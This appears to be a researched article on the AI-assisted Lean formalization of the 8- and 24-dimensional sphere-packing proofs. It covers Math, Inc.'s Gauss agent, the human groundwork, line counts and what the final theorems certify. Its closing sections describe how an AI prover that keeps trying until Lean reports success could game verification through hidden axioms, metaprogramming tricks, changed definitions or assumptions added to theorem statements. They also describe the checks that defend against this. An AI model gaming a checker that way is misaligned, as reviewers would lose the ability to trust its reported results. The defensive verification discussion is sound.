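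Hariharan reduced this to a version of Cauchy's theorem for a quarter circle and two sides of the square around it. One possible proof replaces the arc with staircases of ever smaller steps, applies the rectangle theorem to each staircase, and takes a limit. Hariharan expected this proof to be very difficult to write in Lean because even defining the sequence of staircases is awkward.

### A path that touches the real line

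The two paths also start at the point 1 on the real line, but φ₀, the eight-dimensional counterpart of φ, is defined only above that line. In *Complex analysis*, a thread on the project's public chat channel, Massot (2025) asked exactly which theorem the team was missing. Antoine Chambert-Loir suggested a known elementary proof of Cauchy's theorem. Like most textbook versions, it requires the function to be holomorphic on an open region that contains the entire path. Buzzard asked whether such a region existed, and Hariharan confirmed that it did not.

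The argument can still work because the function becomes extremely small near 1. On this part of the path, the factor that multiplies the exponential is φ₀(−1/(z − 1))(z − 1)². At the point z = 1 + iε this equals −ε²φ₀(i/ε). Since the series for φ₀ begins with 518,400q, the size of this factor is about

518,400 ε² exp(−2π/ε).

For ε = 0.1 that is already less than 3 × 10⁻²⁴. The arc also leaves the point 1 vertically, and the function vanishes in the same way along it. As Mario Carneiro proposed in the thread, one can therefore cut off a small piece of the region near 1, apply Cauchy's theorem to the rest, and let the piece shrink to nothing.

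Before that, a wrong sign had convinced Buzzard that the integral might not exist. The blueprint gave exp(−2πiz) as the order of magnitude of φ₀ high above the real line. At z = it this is exp(2πt), which grows with t, whereas φ₀ shrinks like exp(−2πt). Lee then found the same sign in Viazovska's published paper. The bound is literally true, because a function that shrinks is also bounded by one that grows, but it is too weak to show that the integral converges.

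*Sphere Packing in Lean* also mistakenly defines a packing as the union of balls of radius r around centres at least r apart, which allows the balls to overlap. The Lean code correctly uses radius r/2.

### The dimension formula and other missing tools

Many steps in the proof are identities between modular forms. The usual way to prove them is with the *dimension formula*, which gives the number of linearly independent modular forms of a given weight. For an even weight k ≥ 0, this number is ⌊k/12⌋ if k leaves remainder 2 on division by 12, and ⌊k/12⌋ + 1 otherwise.

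For weight 12 the formula gives 2, so two forms of this weight are equal if their first two coefficients agree. Without the formula, one would have to compare infinitely many coefficients. The series for E₄³ begins 1 + 720q and the one for E₆² begins 1 − 1,008q, so (E₄³ − E₆²)/1728 begins with q. The infinite product Δ also begins with q, so the two are equal.

Mathlib lacked this formula. Its standard proof counts the zeros of a modular form by integrating around a region with a curved side, which requires the missing contour integrals. Birkbeck worked with David Loeffler on the main ingredients, and the team completed a non-standard proof that avoids these integrals. The team then formalized Ramanujan's formulas for the derivatives of E₂, E₄ and E₆, which Lee's proof of the inequalities depends on.

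Some of the other gaps involved points that a mathematician would barely notice. Mathlib had a theorem that turns a Schwartz function g on the line into a Schwartz function g(|x|²) in any dimension. But the pieces of a, written as functions of s = |x|², behave like exp(−s), which becomes enormous for large negative s. They are therefore not Schwartz functions on the whole line, and the theorem did not apply, even though |x|² is never negative. The team needed a version whose conditions apply only to nonnegative inputs.

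Mathlib's Poisson summation formula covered sums over the whole numbers, but the linear programming bound needs sums over lattices in n dimensions. Inequalities between integrals also took extra work. Lean defines the integral of a non-integrable function as 0, so deducing an inequality between the integrals of f and g from f ≤ g requires a proof that g is integrable.

Even arithmetic with complex numbers needed a new tool. Lean could check 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 automatically, but not (1 + i)(1 + i·i·i) = 2. Hariharan and Yunzhou Xie, guided by Heather Macbeth, wrote a procedure called `norm_numI` that splits such expressions into real and imaginary parts and simplifies each separately.

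By January 2026 the volunteers had formalized much of the proof, but several essential steps were missing. Some existed only as *pull requests*, proposed code changes awaiting the maintainers' approval.

| Part of the proof | State before Gauss's five-day run |
|---|---|
| Definitions, E8 packing and statement of the theorem | Written |
| Dimension formula and derivative identities | Proved |
| Sine formula | Proved for a in a pull request |
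| a and b are eigenfunctions | No formal proof |
| Final inequalities | Supporting theory written, proof unfinished |
| Poisson summation in n dimensions | In progress |

The volunteers met online and at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where Hariharan was now a doctoral student. He announced these meetings in *Weekly Packathons @ CMU* (Hariharan, 2025), a thread that continued into 2026. The topics for 27 January were Poisson summation, integrability, and the step from periodic packings to all packings.

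### Gauss and the strong prime number theorem

According to Math, Inc., Gauss searches the mathematical literature, writes Lean code and checks the code with Lean's compiler. Math, Inc.'s *Introducing Gauss, an agent for autoformalization* (2025) reports that Gauss can work on its own for hours. The company has disclosed little about Gauss's internal design, and someone who attended its September 2025 talk at MIT found the talk very light on technical details.

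Gauss's first large test was the strong prime number theorem. The ordinary prime number theorem estimates how many primes lie up to a large number, and the strong version also limits the error in the estimate. In 2025 Gauss and its makers formalized the strong version in three weeks, producing about 25,000 lines of Lean with about 1,100 theorems and definitions. The January 2026 version of Gauss formalized the same theorem in two to three days.

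People had guided the 2025 run closely. In *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, Poiroux (2025) explained that mathematicians wrote the blueprint and revised it whenever Gauss got stuck. When Gauss could not prove a statement, it returned an analysis of the problem. Sometimes the step was too large, the Lean statement did not match the intended one, or the informal statement was wrong. A mathematician then corrected the statement or added intermediate steps. The team also checked the most important Lean statements by hand. Some of the last files adapted code from a public project led by Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao.

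Several readers of the finished code noticed that it introduced few new concepts. Jason Rute counted about 30 definitions, all very basic, and thought that a project with many new definitions would be a much harder test. Sphere packing needed more definitions than the prime number theorem, but the volunteers had already written them by the time Gauss attempted it.

### Thirty filled gaps, then silence

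In late October 2025 another company, Harmonic, offered the sphere-packing team the use of its system Aristotle. Math, Inc. got in touch soon afterwards. At a meeting with Jared Lichtman and his colleagues, the maintainers learned that Gauss had already filled 30 of the project's `sorry`s, including a version of a contour integral that the team had struggled with for months. Math, Inc. submitted some but not all of these proofs to the project.

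Several AI systems were working on the same code, and two contributions had already repeated existing work. In early December, Hariharan (2025), in *PRs*, therefore asked everyone who ran Aristotle or Gauss to check the list of pull requests first.

The maintainers nevertheless wanted more help from AI. For a conference in Bologna that month, they planned to give several systems the same three tasks from the blueprint, under equal conditions. They postponed the test because only one company was able and willing to give them direct access to its model. At the conference, Hariharan and Viazovska invited AI companies to join the project. The mathematician Cameron Freer then submitted 36 pull requests within a few weeks, using Anthropic's Claude with Lean instructions he had written.

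By then Math, Inc. had stopped writing to the team, and the maintainers assumed it had lost interest. In Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*, Poiroux explains that the company was too small to improve Gauss and work on the project at the same time, so it concentrated on Gauss. When the new version was ready, the company tested it on the eight-dimensional proof. Poiroux says the complete proof was a total surprise. Math, Inc., however, says that after the autumn's results it set itself the goal of completing the project.

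### The five-day run

Gauss started from a copy of the public repository and had a sorry-free proof after five days. In *Discussion for Autoformalization*, Hariharan (2026) collected questions about how much people had helped. Poiroux answered that this time nobody had changed the blueprint or given Gauss any mathematical hints. People had asked it to move the code to a newer version of Lean, reorganize the files and correct `norm_numI`, without saying how. Poiroux had also merged the result with the volunteers' latest changes by hand.

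Poiroux identified the version Gauss started from but said he could not share the history of later changes. Outsiders can therefore compare the first and final versions, but they have only the company's account of what happened in between.

Hariharan and colleagues report that the project grew from about 20,000 lines to 80,000 during the run. Gauss then shortened and reorganized the code, reducing it to 60,000 lines. They say this cleanup was harder than producing the proof. People had written at most a third of the final lines, though line counts are a poor measure of mathematical content, especially since Gauss often repeated similar passages.

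EPFL's news article *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* understates Gauss's contribution by describing it as help with certain intermediate steps, since the missing steps included the proof that a and b are eigenfunctions. To handle the difficult paths in that proof, Gauss used a wedge-shaped region and the *Poincaré lemma*, which in this setting provides an antiderivative for a holomorphic function on a region of suitable shape. The integral along any path in the region is then the antiderivative's value at the end minus its value at the start, so two paths with the same endpoints give the same result. This avoids both the staircases and the Jordan curve theorem. Junyan Xu had suggested using an antiderivative in the June 2025 discussion, together with a limit to deal with the point on the real line.

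The blueprint mentioned, as a natural corollary, that modular forms with fewer symmetries also make up finite-dimensional spaces. Gauss proved this, although the theorem does not need it, then dropped the proof when shortening the code. Poiroux restored it after Birkbeck asked for it.

Gauss's share of the credit depends partly on who wrote the definitions, since bad ones can make even simple proofs difficult. When Buzzard asked, Birkbeck said he thought people had written all the important ones. He had used an AI tool to list the definitions Gauss added. It found 161, and those he looked at were mostly basic, such as a name for the complex numbers with positive real part. Gauss thus filled in the details of a design that others had spent almost two years working out.

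Gauss also found typos. Scientific American reports that Math, Inc.'s systems can detect and correct minor errors in papers. None of the errors found so far in Viazovska's proof affects the theorem.

According to Math, Inc.'s announcement, the maintainers estimated that finishing with existing tools would have taken them six more months. Nobody can test that estimate now, but if it is roughly right, the run saved about six months on a project that had already taken nearly two years.

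### The meeting in Pittsburgh

At 10 p.m. on 29 January 2026, Hariharan received an email from Jesse Han, the chief executive of Math, Inc. Han would be in Pittsburgh the next day and suggested coffee. Hariharan arranged to meet him in the morning and invited his doctoral supervisor, Jeremy Avigad.

Han asked for help with the 24-dimensional case, and Hariharan suggested finishing dimension 8 first. According to the Lean community's history, Han replied that Gauss had already finished it.

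## February 2026: the 24-dimensional proof in two weeks

On 30 January 2026, Jesse Han asked for help with dimension 24, presumably because he expected Gauss to need it. Nobody has said what kind of help he wanted, and no published account mentions the sphere-packing team giving any. Within weeks, Gauss had a sorry-free proof of the 24-dimensional theorem. After a talk later that year, a listener asked whether the eight-dimensional work would extend easily to dimension 24. Viazovska replied, in *Formalizing the sphere packing problem*, that Gauss had already done it but her team had not yet looked into the result.

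### From the Pittsburgh meeting to the announcement

After the meeting, the maintainers reviewed the eight-dimensional code in a private repository. According to the Lean community's history of the project, the 24-dimensional proof arrived during this review. Viazovska recalls that she learned of the eight-dimensional proof when Poiroux, a doctoral student at EPFL and an employee of Math, Inc., told her he had a belated Christmas present for her.

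The maintainers announced the eight-dimensional proof on 23 February, and Hariharan opened a public discussion of it the same day. Math, Inc.'s announcement of both proofs was online by 2 March, when a reader linked to it on the forum Hacker News.

Math, Inc. says that the 24-dimensional run took two weeks and that the code was finished in February, but does not give the start or end date. The eight-dimensional proof existed by 30 January, 24 days before the maintainers announced it, so the two-week run could have taken place while that proof was under review.

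Lichtman (2026) gives a shorter time in *Scaling up autoformalization*, the abstract of a talk on 31 March. He writes that Gauss assisted with dimension 8 and formalized dimension 24 "in the subsequent week". He may have been thinking of the public announcements, which came exactly a week apart. Or Gauss may have reached a first complete proof after one week and spent the second shortening it. Neither Lichtman nor the company has confirmed either explanation.

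Two weeks is better supported than one. Math, Inc. also describes the work on both dimensions as a three-week effort, which fits five days for dimension 8 plus two weeks for dimension 24, but not five days plus one week. EPFL gives two weeks too, though it probably took the number from the company.

### The paper and the existing code

Math, Inc. says that the only input was the 2016 paper by Cohn and colleagues, which is 17 pages long in its published version, and that Gauss supplemented it with its own literature searches. Gauss had no blueprint for dimension 24, so it had less guidance than in its two earlier large projects.

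| Project | What people had prepared | Human help during the run | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prime number theorem, 2025 | A blueprint | Mathematicians revised the blueprint when Gauss got stuck | Three weeks |
| Sphere packing in dimension 8, January 2026 | A blueprint and about 20,000 lines of Lean | Technical requests, no mathematical hints | Five days |
| Sphere packing in dimension 24, February 2026 | General definitions and tools from the eight-dimensional project | Undisclosed | Two weeks |

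The paper was the only description of the new theorem that Gauss received, but Gauss also had the eight-dimensional code to build on. Math, Inc. counts the 24-dimensional proof as an extension of that code, which grew from 70,000 to about 200,000 lines. Poiroux's remark to Scientific American that the company gave Gauss the paper and "nothing else" therefore needs some qualification.

### What made dimension 24 harder

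Han's explanation was that Lean lacked much of the necessary background on the Leech lattice, above all its uniqueness. In eight dimensions, people had defined the E8 lattice and its packing before Gauss began. The main eight-dimensional theorem, as Hariharan and colleagues state it, equates two densities and does not include uniqueness. But the 2016 theorem also includes the result that the Leech lattice is the only optimal periodic packing in 24 dimensions.

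Cohn and colleagues cite earlier work for uniqueness, but a formal proof has to include the cited arguments, down to the uniqueness of the Golay code. Gauss probably needed to search the literature most for this part, since the paper contains almost none of the argument.

The density theorem does not depend on any of this. If Han is right about uniqueness, dimension 24 was harder partly because much of the extra work went into proving a statement outside the scope of the eight-dimensional project.

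The missing blueprint is a likely second reason, although neither Han nor Math, Inc. gives it as one. Hariharan and colleagues stress that Gauss worked directly from the human-written code and blueprint in dimension 8, and they conclude that detailed proof strategies matter. For dimension 24, Gauss had to break the argument into small steps itself. The finished code is about 120,000 lines long, or roughly 7,000 lines for each page of the paper.

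The other two reasons are inferences from the mathematics. One is the size of the modular forms. In eight dimensions, the numerator of φ₀ is the square of E₂E₄ − E₆. The constant terms of E₂E₄ and E₆ cancel, so the difference begins with 720q and its square with 518,400q². This one cancellation is enough to show that φ₀, which is the square divided by Δ, tends to zero high above the real line.

In 24 dimensions the numerator of φ is a sum of five products, and three coefficients have to cancel because the denominator is Δ². For the constant term, the calculation is

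25 − 49 + 48 + 25 − 49 = 0,

and for the coefficient of q it is

24,000 + 37,632 − 2,304 − 26,400 − 32,928 = 0.

The coefficient of q² must also vanish. A formal proof has to derive all three results from the series for E₂, E₄ and E₆. It also has to separate five terms of t¹⁰φ(i/t) that do not decay as t grows, compared with three for t²φ₀(i/t) in dimension 8. Each of these calculations adds code, though none requires a new idea.

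The other mathematical reason is the third inequality, which controls f̂ at distances below √2 and has no counterpart in dimension 8. How much work it added depends on how Gauss proved it. Viazovska said in her talk that Gauss seemed to have found a certificate even for the original, more computational proof of the inequalities. This makes it more plausible that Gauss could have formalized the 2016 appendix's calculation, which uses truncated series and Sturm's theorem. But she was speaking mainly about dimension 8, so her remark doesn't show which proof Gauss used in dimension 24.

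### What made it easier

Viazovska also told her audience that the two papers are very similar in structure, and that finishing dimension 8 would help with dimension 24. She was talking about her own team's plans to produce clean code, but Gauss had the same advantage, because the eight-dimensional project already contained most of the general theory when Gauss started on dimension 24.

| Available from dimension 8 | Use in dimension 24 |
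|---|---|
| Definitions of a packing, its density and the optimal density in any dimension d | Set d = 24 |
| The linear programming bound | Apply it to the new auxiliary function |
| Poisson summation for lattices, and the step from periodic packings to all packings | No new proof needed |
| E₂, E₄, E₆, Δ and the theta functions, with rules for their derivatives | Build φ and ψ_I from them |
| Changes of path for the integrals in a and b | Replace z² by z¹⁰ and use the new forms |

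Viazovska and Hariharan et al. describe the tools in the left-hand column. Math, Inc. has not published a list of what Gauss reused, so the right-hand column is inferred from the mathematics.

The dimension formula for modular forms shows why such tools carry over. *Formalizing modular forms* (Loeffler, 2026) outlines the volunteers' proof, which avoids difficult integrals. They first showed that no nonzero modular form has negative weight, by treating a form as a function of q and applying the *maximum modulus principle*. By this principle, a holomorphic function that reaches its largest absolute value inside a region is constant there.

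They then used Δ, which has weight 12, begins with q and has no zeros in the upper half-plane. If a form of weight k has no constant term, dividing it by Δ gives a form of weight k − 12. Repeating this eventually leads to a negative weight, where the only form is zero.

In weight 16, for example, subtracting a multiple of E₄⁴ removes the constant term. Dividing the remainder by Δ gives a form of weight 4. Subtracting a multiple of E₄ and dividing by Δ again gives a form of weight −8, which must be zero. Every modular form of weight 16 is therefore a combination of E₄⁴ and E₄Δ, and its first two coefficients determine it. The part of φ's numerator without E₂ is a modular form of weight 16. The same argument works for higher weights, with more rounds of subtraction and division.

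According to Loeffler, proving that Δ has the right transformation law was much harder than proving that it has no zeros. The volunteers proved the transformation law by relating the derivative of Δ to E₂. Gauss could use the result in dimension 24 without proving it again.

The path that touches the real line, which had held up the volunteers for months, is no worse in dimension 24. On the path that starts at 1, the factor that multiplies the exponential in the eigenfunction a is φ(−1/(z − 1))(z − 1)¹⁰. At z = 1 + iε its size is about

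3,657,830,400 ε¹⁰ exp(−2π/ε).

For ε = 0.1 this is less than 2 × 10⁻²⁸, even smaller than in dimension 8, so the same method works. Gauss had already formalized a change of path for exactly these shapes.

### Sorting out the line counts

Published line counts for the project seem to contradict one another, mainly because some writers give the total for both dimensions as the figure for one.

| Source | Lines of code | What the figure describes |
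|---|---|---|
| Hariharan and colleagues | 20,000, then 80,000, then 60,000 | Dimension 8 before the run, after it and after shortening |
| Math, Inc. | 70,000, then about 200,000 | The whole project before and after dimension 24 |
| Poiroux in Scientific American | About 120,000 | Dimension 24 |
| Math, Inc. | 500,000 | The peak before automatic refactoring |
| EPFL | Over 200,000 | Dimension 24 alone, according to the article |
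| Loeffler | 200,000, later 50,000 | Dimension 8 alone, according to the slides |

The first three rows roughly agree. Math, Inc.'s totals leave about 130,000 lines for dimension 24, close to Poiroux's 120,000. The company's starting figure of 70,000 is between the two sizes that Hariharan and colleagues report for the eight-dimensional code after the run. If that code had 60,000 lines in the released version, dimension 24 accounts for about 140,000. A range of 120,000 to 140,000 lines covers all these estimates and is 60 to 70 per cent of the project.

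EPFL seems to have attributed the combined total to dimension 24, and Loeffler seems to have attributed it to dimension 8. Loeffler's later figure of 50,000 is close to Birkbeck's rough estimate of the size of the eight-dimensional pull request.

The code peaked at 500,000 lines before Gauss removed much of it. Math, Inc. also used Gauss to *refactor* the code, which means reorganizing it without changing what it does. By Hariharan and colleagues' count, the eight-dimensional code never exceeded 80,000 lines. If the peak refers to both dimensions together, as Math, Inc.'s wording suggests, the 24-dimensional part must have had more than 400,000 lines at one point, and Gauss then reduced it to about a third of that size.

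Lichtman called the result the single largest Lean proof in history, as of March 2026. He also wrote that Gauss had scaled up code generation by three orders of magnitude in a year. The company's finished proofs grew by less. Math, Inc. lists 3,500 lines for a proof from June 2025, and 200,000 lines is 57 times that. Even the 500,000-line peak is 143 times that, so Lichtman may have been counting code that Gauss wrote and discarded.

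Size is also a poor measure of difficulty. Gauss wrote about twice as many lines for dimension 24 as the whole eight-dimensional project contains, even though many of the tools already existed. Uniqueness and the larger modular forms explain part of the extra length, and Gauss's style may explain more of it.

### How the code is organized

Math, Inc. keeps Gauss's code in a public copy of the volunteers' repository. The eight-dimensional part largely follows their division of the proof. The `ModularForms` folder contains results such as the dimension formula, and the `MagicFunction` folder has separate subfolders for the eigenfunctions a and b. The volunteers had planned one file for the proof that a is an eigenfunction and another for b, but Gauss created a folder for each proof.

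On 26 February Poiroux reported in Hariharan's thread on the weekly meetings that he was having trouble splitting the eight-dimensional code into modular forms, the auxiliary function and the inequalities. The parts depended heavily on one another because Gauss had introduced new definitions and theorems in each that the others used. The most natural order was modular forms, then the auxiliary function, then the inequalities, but reviewers of the later parts would have to wait for the earlier ones.

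Viazovska showed her audience a diagram of Gauss's proof of Poisson summation, which consists of about 80 connected declarations in five folders. Gauss defines a unit cube and proves that it is measurable, meaning that it has a well-defined volume. It then proves a weaker version, which follows immediately from the first. The proof also includes a separate lemma stating that 4 = 2 + 2.

Hariharan and colleagues found trivial facts with their own lemmas in the eight-dimensional code, as well as complicated proofs hundreds of lines long. Gauss also proved special cases of theorems already in Mathlib, such as the Fourier transforms of particular Gaussians. If it worked the same way in dimension 24, some of the new code may repeat eight-dimensional arguments with different numbers. The published line counts do not divide the 24-dimensional code by topic, so they do not show how much of it deals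 with the Leech lattice rather than the auxiliary function or the inequalities.

Changes in Mathlib can also break Gauss's code. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compiled the sphere-packing code with a newer version of Mathlib in October 2026, and 20 per cent of its theorems failed. Theorems in Mathlib change their names and forms over time, so these failures do not mean that the proofs were wrong. But in the Carleson project, a large formalization written by people, only 222 of 4,898 theorems failed, or less than 5 per cent. The comparison is rough because code written for an older version of Mathlib is affected by more changes. Viazovska had a similar concern about the eight-dimensional code, where Gauss sometimes used Lean's proof-finding tools in ways that updates could easily break.

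### How autonomous was the run?

A reader of Math, Inc.'s announcement concluded on Hacker News that Gauss had apparently formalized the result entirely on its own. Another reader replied by quoting Avigad, who had attended the Pittsburgh meeting. Avigad wrote that Gauss's success was built on almost two years of creative work and planning by people.

His point applies most directly to dimension 8, where people supplied both the plan and the important definitions. Their contribution to dimension 24 was less direct. People wrote at most a tenth of the code for both dimensions, but that tenth includes the definitions of a packing and its density, on which the meaning of both theorems depends. It also includes much of the theory of modular forms that the 24-dimensional proof needs.

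If Math, Inc.'s account is complete, it is therefore fair to say that Gauss formalized the 2016 paper in Lean autonomously. Calling the whole project autonomous would be misleading, because Gauss started with a library that people had designed and it had completed, and the new proof closely resembled the one it had just finished.

Only Math, Inc. knows how much people intervened during the two weeks. Poiroux answered detailed questions about dimension 8, but when someone asked how many parts of the task Gauss had worked on in parallel, he gave only the total time. The company has not published a comparable account for dimension 24. It has not disclosed the computing power or cost, the number of failed attempts, the papers Gauss found in its searches, or any instructions people gave it. Math, Inc. acknowledges support from expMath, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, but does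 not say how much of that money went into this run.

These gaps make it harder to judge Gauss's abilities and to estimate what another proof would require. They do not affect whether the finished proof is correct, but they leave it unclear who wrote the definitions. In dimension 8, the maintainers could check that Gauss had left their definitions unchanged. If the 2016 paper was the only input for dimension 24, Gauss must have written the definition of the Leech lattice, and the maintainers had no earlier version of their own to compare it with.

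## What the Lean kernel checked and what the two theorems certify

The kernel accepted a proof of one final theorem in each dimension. What these theorems certify depends on a few definitions, such as those of a packing and its density. For dimension 8, people wrote all of these definitions before Gauss began, and Hariharan and colleagues print them in their paper. The definitions fill about two dozen lines, not counting that of the E8 lattice.

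### The eight-dimensional statement

In Lean, a `structure` bundles data with the conditions the data must satisfy. A packing in d dimensions, `SpherePacking d`, has four parts, shown here without some annotations.

| Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `centers : Set (EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin d))` | Any set of points in d-dimensional space |
| `separation : ℝ` | A real number |
| `separation_pos : 0 < separation` | The number is positive |
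| `centers_dist : Pairwise (separation ≤ dist · ·)` | Any two different centres are at least that far apart |

A separate definition gives every ball the radius `separation / 2`. The balls do not include their surfaces, so two balls whose centres are exactly the separation apart do not overlap.

`EuclideanSpace` is essential because Mathlib's plainer type for lists of d numbers defines the distance between two points as the largest difference between corresponding coordinates. With that distance, the "balls" are cubes, which can fill space.

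The structure does not require the centres to repeat in a regular pattern, so it covers disordered packings. It also allows a separation smaller than the shortest distance between centres, which makes the balls smaller than they could be and so cannot raise the density.

For a packing S and a radius R, the finite density is the share of a large ball around the origin that S covers:

```lean
volume (S.balls ∩ ball 0 R) / volume (ball 0 R)
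```

The density of S is the *limit superior* of these values:

```lean
limsup S.finiteDensity atTop
```

To compute it, take the least upper bound of the finite densities at all radii beyond some R₀. This bound can only fall or stay the same as R₀ grows, and the density is the value it approaches. The packing constant is then the least upper bound of the densities of all packings in d dimensions:

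```lean
⨆ S : SpherePacking d, S.density
```

Sphere Packing in R^8 shows in *Sphere Packings* that all these quantities are extended nonnegative real numbers, which include infinity, so every set of them has a least upper bound. If they were ordinary real numbers, a reader would have to check that the set of densities is bounded, because Mathlib assigns 0 as the least upper bound of an unbounded set of real numbers.

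`E8Packing` has separation √2 and its centres at the points of E8. It is a periodic packing, which in Lean is a `SpherePacking` together with a lattice whose vectors move centres to centres. Lean accepts this definition only with a proof that different points of E8 are at least √2 apart. Sphere Packing in R^8's *The E8 Lattice* formalizes two definitions of the lattice, one of them by coordinates, and proves them equivalent. The final theorem is

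```lean
SpherePackingConstant 8 = E8Packing.density
```

The theorem has no assumptions, since no hypotheses appear between its name and this equation. `E8Packing` is one of the packings that determine the constant, so its density cannot exceed the constant. The hard part is proving that no other packing is denser.

The equation does not include the number π⁴/384, which *Sphere Packing in Lean* gives in a separate theorem about the density of the E8 packing.

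Hariharan and colleagues state the linear programming bound for a function f that is zero or negative from distance 1 onward. The density is then at most f(0)/f̂(0) times the volume of a ball of radius ½. Viazovska's function g changes sign at √2, so the bound has to be applied to f(x) = g(√2x). This rescaling divides the value of the Fourier transform at 0 by (√2)⁸ = 16, which multiplies the bound by 16. A ball of radius ½ has volume π⁴/6144, so the bound is π⁴/384. In their prose, they apply the bound to g itself, which would give a limit 16 times too low. The slip does not affect the formal theorem, because the kernel checks only the code.

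### How one changed definition would make the theorem trivial

Deleting `/ 2` from the definition of the balls would reproduce a mistake in the first chapter of the Sphere Packing in Lean blueprint, *Sphere packings*. The next chapter, *Density of packings*, uses the correct radius.

The balls of the E8 packing would then have radius √2 and would cover all of space. Any point can be moved to a point of the checkerboard lattice D8 by rounding each coordinate to the nearest whole number and, if the sum is odd, rounding the coordinate with the largest error the other way. The distance moved is at most √2, and it equals √2 only if every coordinate of the original point is half an odd number. In that case, the shifted copy of D8 in E8 has a point within distance 1. So every point of space is less than √2 from a point of E8.

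With the changed definition, `E8Packing` would have density 1. No density can exceed 1, so the packing constant would also be 1, and the theorem would reduce to 1 = 1. Its proof would need no Fourier transforms or modular forms. The text of the final theorem would not change, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof. The same change would make the 24-dimensional theorem trivial, because the balls would have radius 2 and every point of space is within √2 of the Leech lattice.

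If someone deleted the condition `centers_dist` instead, overlapping balls would raise the packing constant to 1 while the density of E8 stayed at 0.2537. The theorem would then be false, and the failure to prove it would expose the mistake. Mistakes that affect both sides of the equation in the same way are more dangerous, because the theorem may still be provable.

Additional theorems can expose such mistakes. With the `/ 2` missing, the theorem that E8 has density π⁴/384 would be false. But the lemma that scaling a packing leaves its density unchanged would hold under either definition, so proving it would not reveal the mistake. People therefore have to read the definitions even when many theorems about them have been proved. For example, in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a paper on system identification, an AI assistant helped the authors write the Lean code,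 and they reviewed the statements themselves.

### The 24-dimensional statement

Math, Inc. describes the 24-dimensional result as a certificate that the Leech lattice achieves the densest possible arrangement of spheres. The company's announcement does not mention uniqueness, quote the Lean theorem or explain how the code defines the Leech lattice. Han's remark that uniqueness was the most important missing background suggests that the code covers it, but the published descriptions do not establish whether the final theorem is only about density or also about uniqueness among periodic packings. The theorem statement in the company's public repository would settle this.

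If the theorem follows the eight-dimensional pattern, it equates `SpherePackingConstant 24` with the density of a Leech lattice packing. This equation does not imply uniqueness, which requires that for every periodic packing whose density equals the constant, some change of scale and rigid motion, possibly with a reflection, carries its centres onto the Leech lattice.

A sorry-free theorem can still be conditional, so anyone who opens the code should also check what the theorem assumes. A formalizer who did not want to prove an older result behind uniqueness, such as the one about the Golay code, could make it an assumption of the final theorem. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026), which describes a large AI-assisted project in quantum complexity theory, reports that its team once turned an unproved premise into an explicit assumption. Lean's list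 of axioms does not show such assumptions, but the command `#check` prints a theorem's complete statement.

Gauss probably wrote the definition of the Leech lattice, perhaps using coordinates from the Golay code, a list of 24 basis vectors, or the description as an even unimodular lattice without vectors of length √2. An error in this definition is less of a worry than it may seem. If the Lean theorem uses the human-written definitions of packing and density, and equates the packing constant with the density of some periodic packing, then that packing is optimal. By the uniqueness part of the 2016 theorem, its centres must form the Leech lattice, up to position and scale.

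In this argument, uniqueness comes from the published proof, not from Lean. The argument also holds only if the general definitions are the ones people wrote for dimension 8. They probably are, since Gauss extended the existing code, but the maintainers have not reported checking this.

### What the maintainers checked

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends different checks for honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, and possibly malicious ones, which may exploit weaknesses in Lean. The manual puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the second group. This makes sense even if the AI system has no intent to deceive, because a system that keeps trying until Lean reports success may find a way to get that result without proving the theorem.

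According to the Lean community's history of the project, the maintainers carried out several checks on the eight-dimensional code.

| Check | What it rules out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changed the definitions | A theorem with the same text but another meaning | Mistakes in the original definitions |
| Only the standard axioms appear | `sorry` anywhere in the proof, invented axioms, results taken from compiled programs | Assumptions in the statement |
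| Quick search for metaprogramming tricks | Obvious attempts to get round the kernel or change the meaning of the code | Well-hidden tricks |
| lean4checker | Theorems added without the kernel's approval | Kernel bugs and altered meanings |

David Renshaw, a contributor to the project, ran lean4checker and inspected the code by hand. The history describes these checks only for dimension 8. It calls the 24-dimensional proof sorry-free, which means that no steps were left unfinished but does not show that anyone compared definitions, examined axioms or ran lean4checker. Viazovska later said that her team had not yet looked into that result, so the maintainers probably had not fully reviewed it by then.

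The three standard axioms are rules that Lean's developers accept without proof. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` allows Lean to treat related objects as equal after grouping them into classes. `Classical.choice` selects an element from any collection known to be nonempty. Together, the three axioms imply that every statement is either true or false. Any `sorry` appears in the list as an extra axiom, `sorryAx`.

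The list also shows when a proof relies on a compiled program. This could matter in dimension 24, where the 2016 proof of the inequalities uses exact calculations with high-degree polynomials. A compiled program does such calculations much faster than the kernel, but the theorem then depends on the compiler as well. For example, the Lean code for *The Sphere Packing Problem in Dimension 4 and the Twenty-Four-Cell Conjecture* (2026) runs a compiled search to establish three counts, and its axiom list includes an additional axiom for each count.

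Metaprogramming is the use of programs that write or alter other code. In Lean, such programs run while Lean processes a file, and they can be used to build new proof-finding tools. But they can also insert a theorem without sending it to the kernel, or change how Lean interprets a statement. After the build, lean4checker passes all the stored theorems through the kernel again, which exposes any inserted theorem whose proof is invalid. It cannot check whether a statement that the kernel accepts still has its intended meaning.

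A stricter tool, Comparator, addresses that problem. A reviewer writes the definitions and the theorem in a trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in isolation, checks it with the kernel and confirms that it proves the theorem in the trusted file. For dimension 24, the file would need only the general definitions, a definition of the Leech lattice and the final statement. A successful run would show exactly what Gauss had proved, and nobody would need to read the proof. According to the manual, Comparator is necessary only in high-risk cases such as prize competitions, and the maintainers do not report using it.

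### How much AI-written proofs need these checks

*AXLE* (2026), which describes an online service for checking Lean proofs, explains why compiling is often not enough for AI-written code. A file can compile because it contains a new axiom, or because a macro has changed what the code means. The service therefore rejects any proof that uses `sorry` or an axiom outside the standard three. It does not recheck the theorems in the kernel, because its developers consider inserted theorems rare in ordinary AI output and want fast results.

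Some tests support this relaxed view. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) listed the axioms of every proof that compiled in its experiments and found no hidden `sorry` in the successful proofs of two AI provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B. The paper notes that such a test does not examine what the theorems mean.

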